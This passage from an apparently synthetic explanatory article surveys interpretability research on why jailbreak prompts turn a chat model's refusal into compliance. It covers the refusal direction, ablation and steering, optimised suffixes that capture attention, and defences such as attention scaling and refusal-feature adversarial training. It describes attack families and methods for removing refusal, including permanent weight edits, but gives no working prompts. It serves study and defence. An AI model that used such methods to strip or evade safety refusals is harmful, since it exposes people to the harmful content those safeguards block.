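# Why jailbreak prompts turn a language model's refusal into compliance: what changes inside the model

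## How chat models refuse and how researchers look inside them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it refuses when a user asks plainly. The request is usually for harmful content, such as a phishing email or a defamatory article. The user keeps the aim of the request but changes the text around it, for example by placing it inside a story or adding a string of odd characters after it. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same, so the cause of the switch from refusal to compliance must lie in what the network computes between prompt and answer. Researchers can record those computations in any model whose weights they hold, and they can change them while the model runs.

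### Safety training and the ways around it

Developers first train a chat model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model learns most of what it knows in this pretraining stage, including information that developers do not want it to give users. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with responses, including some harmful instructions paired with refusals. Many developers add a stage in which people or other AI systems rate answers, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely.

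*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes an experiment that put a marker token in front of every response in the training data, one marker for refusals and another for ordinary answers. After training, starting a response with the refusal marker made a refusal very likely, though not certain. Ordinary chat models have no such marker, but their refusals open with a few stock phrases, and "I'm sorry" probably has much the same effect.

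Training adjusts the network's weights until it produces refusals on the training examples. Developers do not give it a rule about harm or choose the internal test that triggers a refusal. A test that works on plain requests can give a different result when the same request is part of a screenplay or written in Zulu.

Attackers exploit this in several ways. Optimised suffixes are usually unreadable strings that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. Roleplay attacks put the request inside a fiction, or give the model a character to play who has no rules. Persuasion attacks leave the request readable and surround it with reasons to help. Encoding attacks write it in a cipher, a computer code or a language that safety training barely covered. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words of agreement, and the model continues from there. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations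 for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) adds that newer attacks also spread a request over several turns of conversation or break it into innocent-looking parts.

### From prompt to first word

Before a chat model processes a request, software puts the request into a template. The template adds marker tokens before the request to open the user's turn, and after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens after the request, called end-of-prompt tokens, are the last the model processes before answering. Because they are the same for every prompt, any difference in the model's internal state at these tokens must come from the text before them, which is why many experiments measure the state there.

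Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined models with 18 to 80 layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

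Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. For token $i$ at layer $l$, Arditi and colleagues write the two steps as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

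After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The first token of an answer is therefore chosen using the vector at the last end-of-prompt token.

The subscript $1{:}i$ in the first equation means that attention at token $i$ draws only on tokens 1 to $i$. Text that comes after a request therefore cannot change the activations on the request itself, at any layer. An optimised suffix can only change activations on the suffix and the end-of-prompt tokens, not on the harmful words. A prefilled answer comes after the end-of-prompt tokens, so it cannot change those either. A story placed before the request can change the activations on the request, because every token of the request can draw on the story. Any explanation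 in which a jailbreak "disguises" a request has to be consistent with this order.

### Finding a direction and changing it

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular attention heads and neurons that produce refusals. In a preview of their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they report that they found the rough outlines of one but gained little insight from it. They then studied the model at a higher level, that of features. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, that the network represents as a direction in activation space.

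The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and the same end-of-prompt token each time, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the mean activation was $(3, 2)$ for harmful prompts and $(-1, 2)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $r = (4, 0)$. Its second coordinate is 0 because both means have a 2 there. Dividing $r$ by its length, 4, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, which points along the first axis.

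Now take a new prompt with the activation $x = (3.2, 1.5)$. Projection measures how far $x$ reaches along the direction: $\hat{r} \cdot x = 3.2$, so the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ is $(3.2, 0)$. Ablation subtracts that part while the model runs,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x) = (3.2, 1.5) - (3.2, 0) = (0, 1.5),$$

and leaves the other coordinate alone. In the real experiment the researchers repeat this at every token and every layer, so that no later component can put the direction back.

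Steering adds a direction instead. Adding $r$ to a harmless activation at $(-1, 2)$ moves it to $(3, 2)$, the harmful mean. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a small push may change nothing, while a large one can move the activation outside the range the network normally produces, and the output then becomes nonsense.

Ablation and steering are not fully symmetrical, because ablation erases whatever the first axis carried without turning a harmful prompt into a typical harmless one. It moved the example to 0 on that axis, while the average harmless prompt sits at $-1$. Ablation also shifts harmless prompts, from $(-1, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$, so careful researchers check that the model still behaves normally on them.

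Patching avoids some of this trouble by using real activations. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other. If a jailbreak produces $(-0.5, 1)$ where the plain, refused request produced $(3.2, 1.5)$, a full patch puts $(3.2, 1.5)$ into the jailbreak run. A patch along $r$ alone gives $(3.2, 1)$. If the model then refuses, that one change was enough to undo the jailbreak. Matching activations is difficult because a jailbreak and a plain request differ in length. Kumar and Ahuja stretch or shrink the plain request to fit. They also tried pairing its tokens at random and were surprised to find that this worked about as well.

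Two further tools read activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from activations. In the example, a probe could use the rule "harmful if the first coordinate exceeds 1". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels for harm, to rewrite each activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most, and the names can mislead. In one jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja analyzed, the last change needed to restore refusal was to strengthen a feature that normally activates on harmless questions. They suspect they had misinterpreted that feature.

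A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that later layers use it. It can also be hard to tell what information the probe has found, because harm and refusal go together in the usual data. For their validation and test sets, Arditi and colleagues removed harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. This makes sense for finding whatever drives refusal, but a direction from such data could represent either the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal, and a probe would score well in both cases.

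Interventions give more direct evidence of what causes refusal. If ablating a direction stops refusals, then refusal depends on it, and if adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, then it is enough to produce refusal. A direction with both effects is called a refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models. They caution that, despite the name, the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could put into words. Even if ablating the direction stops refusals, a jailbreak may work by a different route. To test whether it works by the same one, researchers have to measure the direction while the jailbreak is running, then restore it and see whether the refusal returns.

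### Deciding whether the model complied

All of these experiments have to judge the model's answer. The outcome that ultimately matters is harmful compliance, which means giving the harmful content requested, but researchers mostly use one of three proxies for it.

Phrase matching identifies refusals by wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve such phrases. The method is crude, but researchers still use it because it takes almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 responses.

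A judge is a second model that reads the answer and decides whether it is harmful.

First-token scoring does not wait for an answer at all. It adds up the probabilities of the few tokens $R$ that usually begin a refusal, often just "I", and converts the sum to log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

A score above zero means a refusal is more likely than not. Computing the score takes a single pass through the network, so researchers can use it to screen hundreds of candidate directions.

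These scoring methods can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests for each, and scored the answers by refusal phrases, by a trained classifier, and by a language model that followed a written rubric. The table shows four of the attacks. Scores can be compared within each row, but the rows don't rank the attacks because the attacks had different numbers of tries.

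| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages (encoding) | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story (roleplay) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

A simple misreading of the task explains the first row. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that one model, Vicuna, gave to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 answers contained no refusal phrase, but they gave no help either. Anyone who counted them as jailbreaks and then studied the activations behind them would be explaining how a model misreads its task.

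*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that phrase matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal, because the answer may open with a warning. An empty output can even count as a successful jailbreak. The phrase screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) treats an empty output as a non-refusal, and a model that never finishes its reasoning text leaves its final answer empty.

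Judges do better, but studies disagree on how much better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best, which splits a request into sub-questions and grades the answer on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on a set of 400 answers. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, reached 88.3%. Arditi and colleagues and Kumar and Ahuja both use this classifier, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found it was right as little as 45% of the time on one model's answers, where guessing would give 50%.

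Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of answers. The audit's 6,642 human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so they leave out the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The worse number is the relevant one for anyone who counts flagged answers as successes. The judge's input also matters. In *SoK*, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts on the same saved answers shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it was given the original request or the attack prompt.

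First-token scores fail in a narrower and more predictable set of cases. Kumar and Ahuja found that a refused request and its successful jailbreak led to answers with the same first word in 10.0% of cases for a Llama model and 5.5% for Gemma 2. This can happen because the model starts to refuse and then complies, or because the attack dictates a format whose first character happens to be "I", as in the refusal. In older models, the first token could be a poor guide to the text more generally. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama 2's most probable first token disagreed with its written answer 51.4% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

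Refusal is also a matter of probability. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack, and it complied with none on a single try. Over 100 tries per request, with ordinary random sampling, the rubric judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand found one for 42%. An internal account of refusal therefore has to explain a shift in probability, and a jailbreak may only need to raise an existing chance of compliance.

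### Two hypotheses from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to explain why jailbreaks work, and it used none of these internal tools. The three researchers tested 30 attack methods, including some variants that served as controls, on the leading models of the time. They read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They proposed two ways safety training fails.

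The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of a set of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreement. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of refusals, succeeded on 25% of the requests, but on none when its rules were reversed to invite an apology. These differences amount to a few requests out of 32, so they support the explanation but don't settle it. The agreement attack never worked on Claude v1.3.

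The second hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms for which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing data as a run of letters and digits. When they wrote requests in Base64 and told the model to answer in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers 34% of the time and Claude v1.3 did so 38% of the time. A model has to be able to read Base64 for this attack to work, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests.

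The two ideas overlap. Encoding only the request worked 9% of the time on GPT-4, far less than encoding the answer as well. Part of the effect must therefore arise as the model writes, with its earlier words steering what follows, which is also how the agreement attack is supposed to work. Combinations of attacks were the most effective, and the best succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every roleplay attack, but under those attacks it also refused a harmless control request. It seems to have learned to refuse the form of the prompt, whatever the prompt asked for.

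The hypotheses are still in use, although the models are long out of date. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the prominent explanation, but says the specific reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalisation, using compound attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

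Both hypotheses describe training and behaviour, but they imply different things about what happens inside the model. If safety training fails to generalise, the internal signal that normally marks a request as harmful should be weak or missing when the request arrives in code. If objectives compete, the signal should be present, but something else should override it. The model could give exactly the same answer in either case. Wei and colleagues could send prompts to GPT-4 and Claude but had no access to their weights, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. They left it to later work to find out whether the effects of safety training could be read from a model's internals.

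## First view: jailbreaks suppress a single refusal signal

The simplest internal explanation of jailbreaks is that they suppress a single refusal signal. A chat model refuses when its activations at the end-of-prompt tokens are far enough along the refusal direction, and a jailbreak is any text that keeps them from getting that far. The rest of the model works as before, so it still has the harmful information and follows instructions, and without the signal it treats the request like any other.

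If this view is right, attacks that look very different have the same effect at the same place. The view also fits the order in which a transformer processes text. An optimised suffix comes after the harmful words, so it doesn't change the activations on them, but it could still change what reaches the end-of-prompt tokens, where the answer begins.

Researchers have good evidence that refusal depends on the refusal direction and that many attacks reduce the model's activation along it. Showing that this reduction causes the model to comply is harder.

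### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They cover two common kinds of safety training, one that uses only example answers and one that also uses preferences between answers.

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed a difference in means at every layer and every end-of-prompt token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five end-of-prompt tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. To choose one, they ran each candidate through three checks on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless requests:

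- They ablated the candidate and measured the average first-token refusal score on harmful requests. The lower the score, the better the candidate.
- They added the candidate on harmless requests. The average refusal score had to rise above zero, the point where a refusal becomes more likely than not.
- They ablated it on harmless requests and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when nothing changes. It had to stay below 0.1.

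They also threw out candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction found there might only make the model output "I", the first word of many refusals, and removing it would block that word without changing the model's decision to refuse. Of the candidates that passed, they kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal the most. The chosen directions came from roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network.

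The main tests used new requests. For ablation, the researchers removed the direction at every token and every layer. For addition, they added the full difference in means $r$ to the activation $x$ of every token, but only at the layer $l^*$ it came from:

$$x^{(l^*)\prime} = x^{(l^*)} + r.$$

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablation cut refusals in every model. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Most of the new answers therefore complied with the harmful request and did not just refuse in different words.

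Adding the refusal signal made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and called a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 70B, where the average refusal score on the 32 harmless validation requests rose only to 0.13, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%.

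Two checks make it less likely that ablation works by breaking something else. With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence, so it had not lost the ability to produce the words. Most scores on tests of general ability also changed little. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, where every model lost between 1 and 6 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by changing the weights, and they see how easy this was as a sign that safety training is brittle.

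The single-signal view describes these models well under plain requests, but it fits Llama 2 less well when the model has its default system prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's request, and Llama 2's default one tells the model to avoid harmful content. On 159 requests from HarmBench, Llama 2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4% of the time with the default one. For the 7B version, the rates were 79.9% and 22.6%. Llama 2 evidently had some other way to avoid harmful answers when instructed to. Qwen 7B did not, since its rate was 75.5% with the Llama 2 system prompt and 79.2% with its own much shorter one.

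### What a suffix does to the signal

None of this involves a jailbreak prompt, so Arditi and colleagues also looked at what an optimised suffix does inside Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their set. They generated 100 suffixes and picked one that worked on a wide range of requests.

They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix matters because adding any text at all might disturb the model. At the last token of the prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction,

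$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. It was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix it dropped sharply, to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

They then traced the drop to particular components. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the projection onto the refusal direction is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLPs (plus a small one from the token's starting vector). The researchers projected each component's output onto the direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions, and the random suffixes did not.

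An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the token in proportion to that weight. On a plain harmful request, the eight heads put much of their weight on the words of the request. Adding the adversarial suffix moved that weight to the suffix. The heads then copied little from the harmful words, which is why they wrote little along the refusal direction.

With this result, the view explains each step from the suffix to the answer. The characters of the suffix change the model's attention, which suppresses the refusal direction, and the model then answers the request. The researchers stress that they showed this for only one suffix in one small model. They wanted to study more suffixes but found it hard to obtain ones that work across many requests and models.

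The refusal signal in newer models also seems to come from a few important contributions. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports the same kind of breakdown for several models. In Mistral 3.2 Small and Qwen3 4B, one early attention component contributes more to the refusal direction than many later ones, although it sits 7 to 10 layers before where the researchers measure the direction. A signal that relies heavily on one early component may be easy to interrupt.

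### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined whether the drop along the refusal direction is typical of optimised suffixes. They used four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 attempts.

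For every attempt, they computed the push, which is how far the suffix lowers the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. For example, if the refusal direction is the first axis and a suffix moves a plain request's activation from $(3.2, 1.5)$ to $(0.2, 2.5)$, the push is 3.0 and the orthogonal shift is 1.0. If the single-signal view is right, the push should predict success and the orthogonal shift should matter little.

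The results mostly agree. Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each quantity changes the odds of success, allowing for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger. In the Qwen model, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 21 when the other quantities were at their averages. The push was the strongest predictor in three of the four models. In Vicuna, the strength of the signal on the plain request mattered more, and requests with a weak signal were easier to jailbreak. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which changed sign between models.

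The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2, where the push multiplied the odds by only about 3. All the measured quantities together explained 19% of the variation in success in that model, compared with 69% in Qwen 2.5. Most of the variation in Llama 3.2 therefore came from something else, perhaps changes in particular directions that are hidden when "everything else" is measured as a single total.

These results are also correlations. A suffix that produced compliance in a quite different way would probably still leave the activations looking less like those of a refusal, and the regression would then look like evidence that the push caused the compliance.

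### Cutting the link from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the attention part of the account by intervening on the model's attention. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and collected 1,200 suffixes from 300 runs of the search. Many of these suffixes are closely related, because the researchers also kept intermediate versions. Combining the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions gave nearly 900,000 jailbreak prompts. The researchers repeated some of the analysis on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B with 100 suffixes each.

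Each suffix was made for a single request, yet most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality, and they wanted to know what inside the model accounts for it.

They began with attention knockout, which blocks information from passing between chosen groups of tokens. A head computes a raw score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function,

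$$A_{j,i} = \frac{e^{s_{j,i}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{j,k}}},$$

where $A_{j,i}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. The researchers did this for every link from the suffix to the end-of-prompt tokens, in all heads and layers, and left the rest of the network alone. The tokens of the answer could still draw on the suffix directly.

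In a sample of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, this cut made nearly all of them fail. Cutting the links from the suffix to the answer made them fail only occasionally. The suffix therefore has its essential effect before the model starts writing its answer.

An agreeable opening such as "Sure" evidently helps a jailbreak, but the suffix contributes something beyond it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the cut works only by preventing that opening. They forced the answer to begin with "Sure", or with spaces or random punctuation, and the cut still defeated nearly every jailbreak. When they prefilled a whole phrase of agreement, the cut defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

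The researchers used patching to test the reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same harmful request, one with a suffix that failed and one with a suffix that worked. They ran the failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at its end-of-prompt tokens with those from the successful one. In most cases the model then complied, although the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly.

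Knockout and patching together give strong evidence of where a suffix acts, but weaker evidence of what it does there. The patched outputs contain all the information that the end-of-prompt tokens gathered from the prompt, and the refusal signal may be only part of it.

### How far a suffix takes over

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up the attention output at the last end-of-prompt token. Let $Y^{(l)}$ be the total that attention adds to this token at layer $l$, and let $Y_T^{(l)}$ be the part copied from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix. The dominance score of the group is

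$$\hat{D}_T^{(l)} = \frac{\langle Y_T^{(l)}, Y^{(l)} \rangle}{\lVert Y^{(l)} \rVert^2}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, so the score counts only the part of a group's contribution that points the same way as the total. Suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, the request $(0.5, -1)$ and the template tokens $(0.5, 0)$. The total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix has a score of $12/16 = 0.75$, and the request and the template have 0.125 each. The scores always add to 1.

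Ben-Tov and colleagues use the term hijacking for an optimised suffix's dominance over the last token. In one request that they examined layer by layer, the suffix dominated that token from about layer 15 onwards, while the request's influence began to fade after layer 7. They then averaged the dominance scores over the upper half of the network for 30 harmful requests with several kinds of suffix, including random words, trivia, formatting instructions and a handwritten demand to agree. The optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds.

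More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma 2, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance at layer 20 and its universality was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. For 100 suffixes on Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because many suffixes came from the same runs.

To rule out the possibility that high dominance simply results from compliance, the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts that the model had refused. Suffixes with higher universality still had higher dominance. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot unexplained, and some suffixes with similar dominance differed widely in how many requests they worked on.

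If hijacking causes the jailbreaks, weakening it should prevent them. Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence that finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the end-of-prompt tokens and scales them down to a tenth of their strength. It works without identifying which part of the prompt is the suffix. They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% were successful jailbreaks without the defence. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's on ordinary requests.

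| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half in every model, with a small loss in quality. The defence weakens links that ordinary answers mostly don't need, which suggests that optimised suffixes push attention far outside its usual range. However, the search that produced these suffixes ran without the defence, and a search against the defended model might find others that work.

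Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, and left its relation to the known harmfulness and refusal directions for later work. They found that optimised suffixes displace the request's contribution at the tokens that matter. It is natural to infer from the Qwen 1.8B study that the refusal signal disappears as a result, because the heads whose attention shifted away from the request in that study were the ones that wrote the signal.

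### Attention under other attacks

Attention might behave differently when the attack is readable text rather than an optimised suffix. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) compared suffixes with two other attacks on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One, AutoDAN, uses an automated search to refine a written template around the request. The other puts many examples of a compliant assistant before the request.

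They added up the attention from the last prompt token to the request, then divided the total under attack by the total for the request alone. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does not reduce this attention. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio over all heads and layers was about 0.8 with a suffix from the start of the search and 0.3 with one from the end. Attention weights add up to 1, so any extra text takes some weight from the request, which probably explains the starting value of 0.8. Extra text cannot explain the further fall to 0.3, because the suffix stayed the same length.

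For all three attacks, Hu and colleagues also replaced varying amounts of the added text with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. Two of these attacks put text before the request, where it can also change the activations on the request, so the loss of attention may be only part of their effect.

Their defence sharpens attention, which concentrates each head's weight on fewer tokens. It reduced attack success in all four models, which the researchers reason could happen in two ways. The heads may concentrate on the request, so that the model refuses, or on the attack text, so that the model misses what the user wants and gives no useful harmful answer. Only the refusals would support the single-signal view, so a lower attack success rate alone does not confirm it.

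A jailbroken model can answer a request in detail even when the measurements seem to show that it has lost information about that request. This is probably because the measurements cover only the end-of-prompt tokens. Once the answer has begun, each new token can attend to the request directly, and nothing in the knockout or patching experiments removed that path. The harmful words can therefore have little effect at the point where a refusal would normally start, yet still shape the answer a few tokens later.

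### Putting the signal back

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) present the most general version of this view in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They argue that many kinds of jailbreak share one mechanism, which amounts to ablating the refusal direction through text. They tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: optimised suffixes, AutoDAN, a set of handwritten templates, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it gets an answer.

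For each attack, they averaged the change in activation from the plain request to the jailbreak across the prompts that had succeeded. In all three models and for all four attacks, this average change pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict at every layer except the earliest.

These averages probably come from samples of uneven size. In the paper's later tests, AutoDAN prompts got harmful answers from Llama 3 only 2.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% for plain requests. An average over successful AutoDAN prompts on that model would include only a handful of cases.

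The researchers then restored the refusal signal while the model processed each successful jailbreak. They set the component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests and changed nothing else. This effectively disabled all four attacks without reducing text quality.

This result is limited evidence, because adding enough of the refusal direction will cause a refusal whatever the prompt has done. It can even make a model refuse to discuss yoga. The experiment does rule out the possibility that these jailbreaks worked mainly by creating a pull towards compliance that could overpower a normal refusal signal. If they had, they would have kept working after the signal was restored to its normal strength. The experiment does not show that the drop along this direction was the only change that mattered, or that the drop came first.

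Yu and colleagues also reasoned that if jailbreaks work by removing the refusal direction, a model that has learned to refuse without it should resist them. They trained the three models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and ablated the direction during part of the training. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 63.5% to 16.6%, and PAIR's fell from 69.7% to 21.8%. Training on the same refusals without ablation lowered the rates only to 57.5% and 43.4%, respectively.

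The prediction held, but results from another training method weaken the inference. That method disturbs the model's input vectors and doesn't use the refusal direction, yet it did about as well against suffixes. Its figures were 19.9% on Mistral 7B and 11.8% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 13.3% for the ablation method on Llama 3 8B. The ablation method was clearly better against PAIR in all three models. Part of its benefit may come from practice at refusing under almost any kind of internal disturbance.

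Some suffixes still jailbroke the retrained Llama 3, and many of these made it answer in another language or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from requests in standard English, and they suggest that a more varied set would help. This implies that attacks exploit more than the direction removed in training.

The idea remains in use. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against ablation, cites Yu and colleagues as its reason for also testing against prompt attacks. How much refusal depends on a single direction may also vary with training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that varied refusal openings in the training data can make ablation less effective.

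### What the direction means

This view explains where optimised suffixes act, which components they affect and why restoring one number per layer can undo them. It explains prefilling less well, because prefilling often works even though it cannot change the signal at the end-of-prompt tokens. Either refusal also requires the signal to stay high while the model writes, or prefilling is a different kind of jailbreak.

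This view also doesn't explain why readable attacks lower the signal. A suffix plausibly does so by capturing the model's attention. A persuasive argument or a story may also draw attention away, but it could also change how the model interprets the request, and a drop along the refusal direction would not distinguish between the two.

Which of these happens depends on whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues leave this open. Yu and colleagues treat the direction as a measure of how harmful the request seems to the model, and conclude that jailbreaks make harmful requests look benign. Ball and colleagues also describe it as the model's representation of harmfulness.

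An experiment on base models, which have gone through pretraining but not chat training, supports the view that the direction represents harm. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, but the direction was already strongly active on those requests and only weakly active on harmless ones. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to something the model could already represent. The odd refusals about yoga and verbs, which cite danger and illegality, also support this view, although a chat model that has learned to justify refusals in those terms might do so even if the direction does not represent harm.

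Other measurements suggest that the refusal direction combines signals that can change independently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction does not capture all of refusal. *HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal along separate directions and finds that PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal is active. PAIR is one of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues said work by removing the refusal direction. Both results can be right if the direction that Yu and colleagues computed from harmful and harmless requests mostly represented harmfulness. In that case, PAIR works by making the model represent the request as less harmful, so the model doesn't refuse.

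## Second view: the model no longer registers the request as harmful

According to the second view, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the model never represents it as harmful. The model's refusal mechanism is intact, but nothing triggers it. If PAIR works this way, other jailbreaks may too.

In this view, the refusal signal is low because the model has already failed to register the request as harmful, whereas in the first view a jailbreak can keep the signal low no matter how strongly the model registers the harm.

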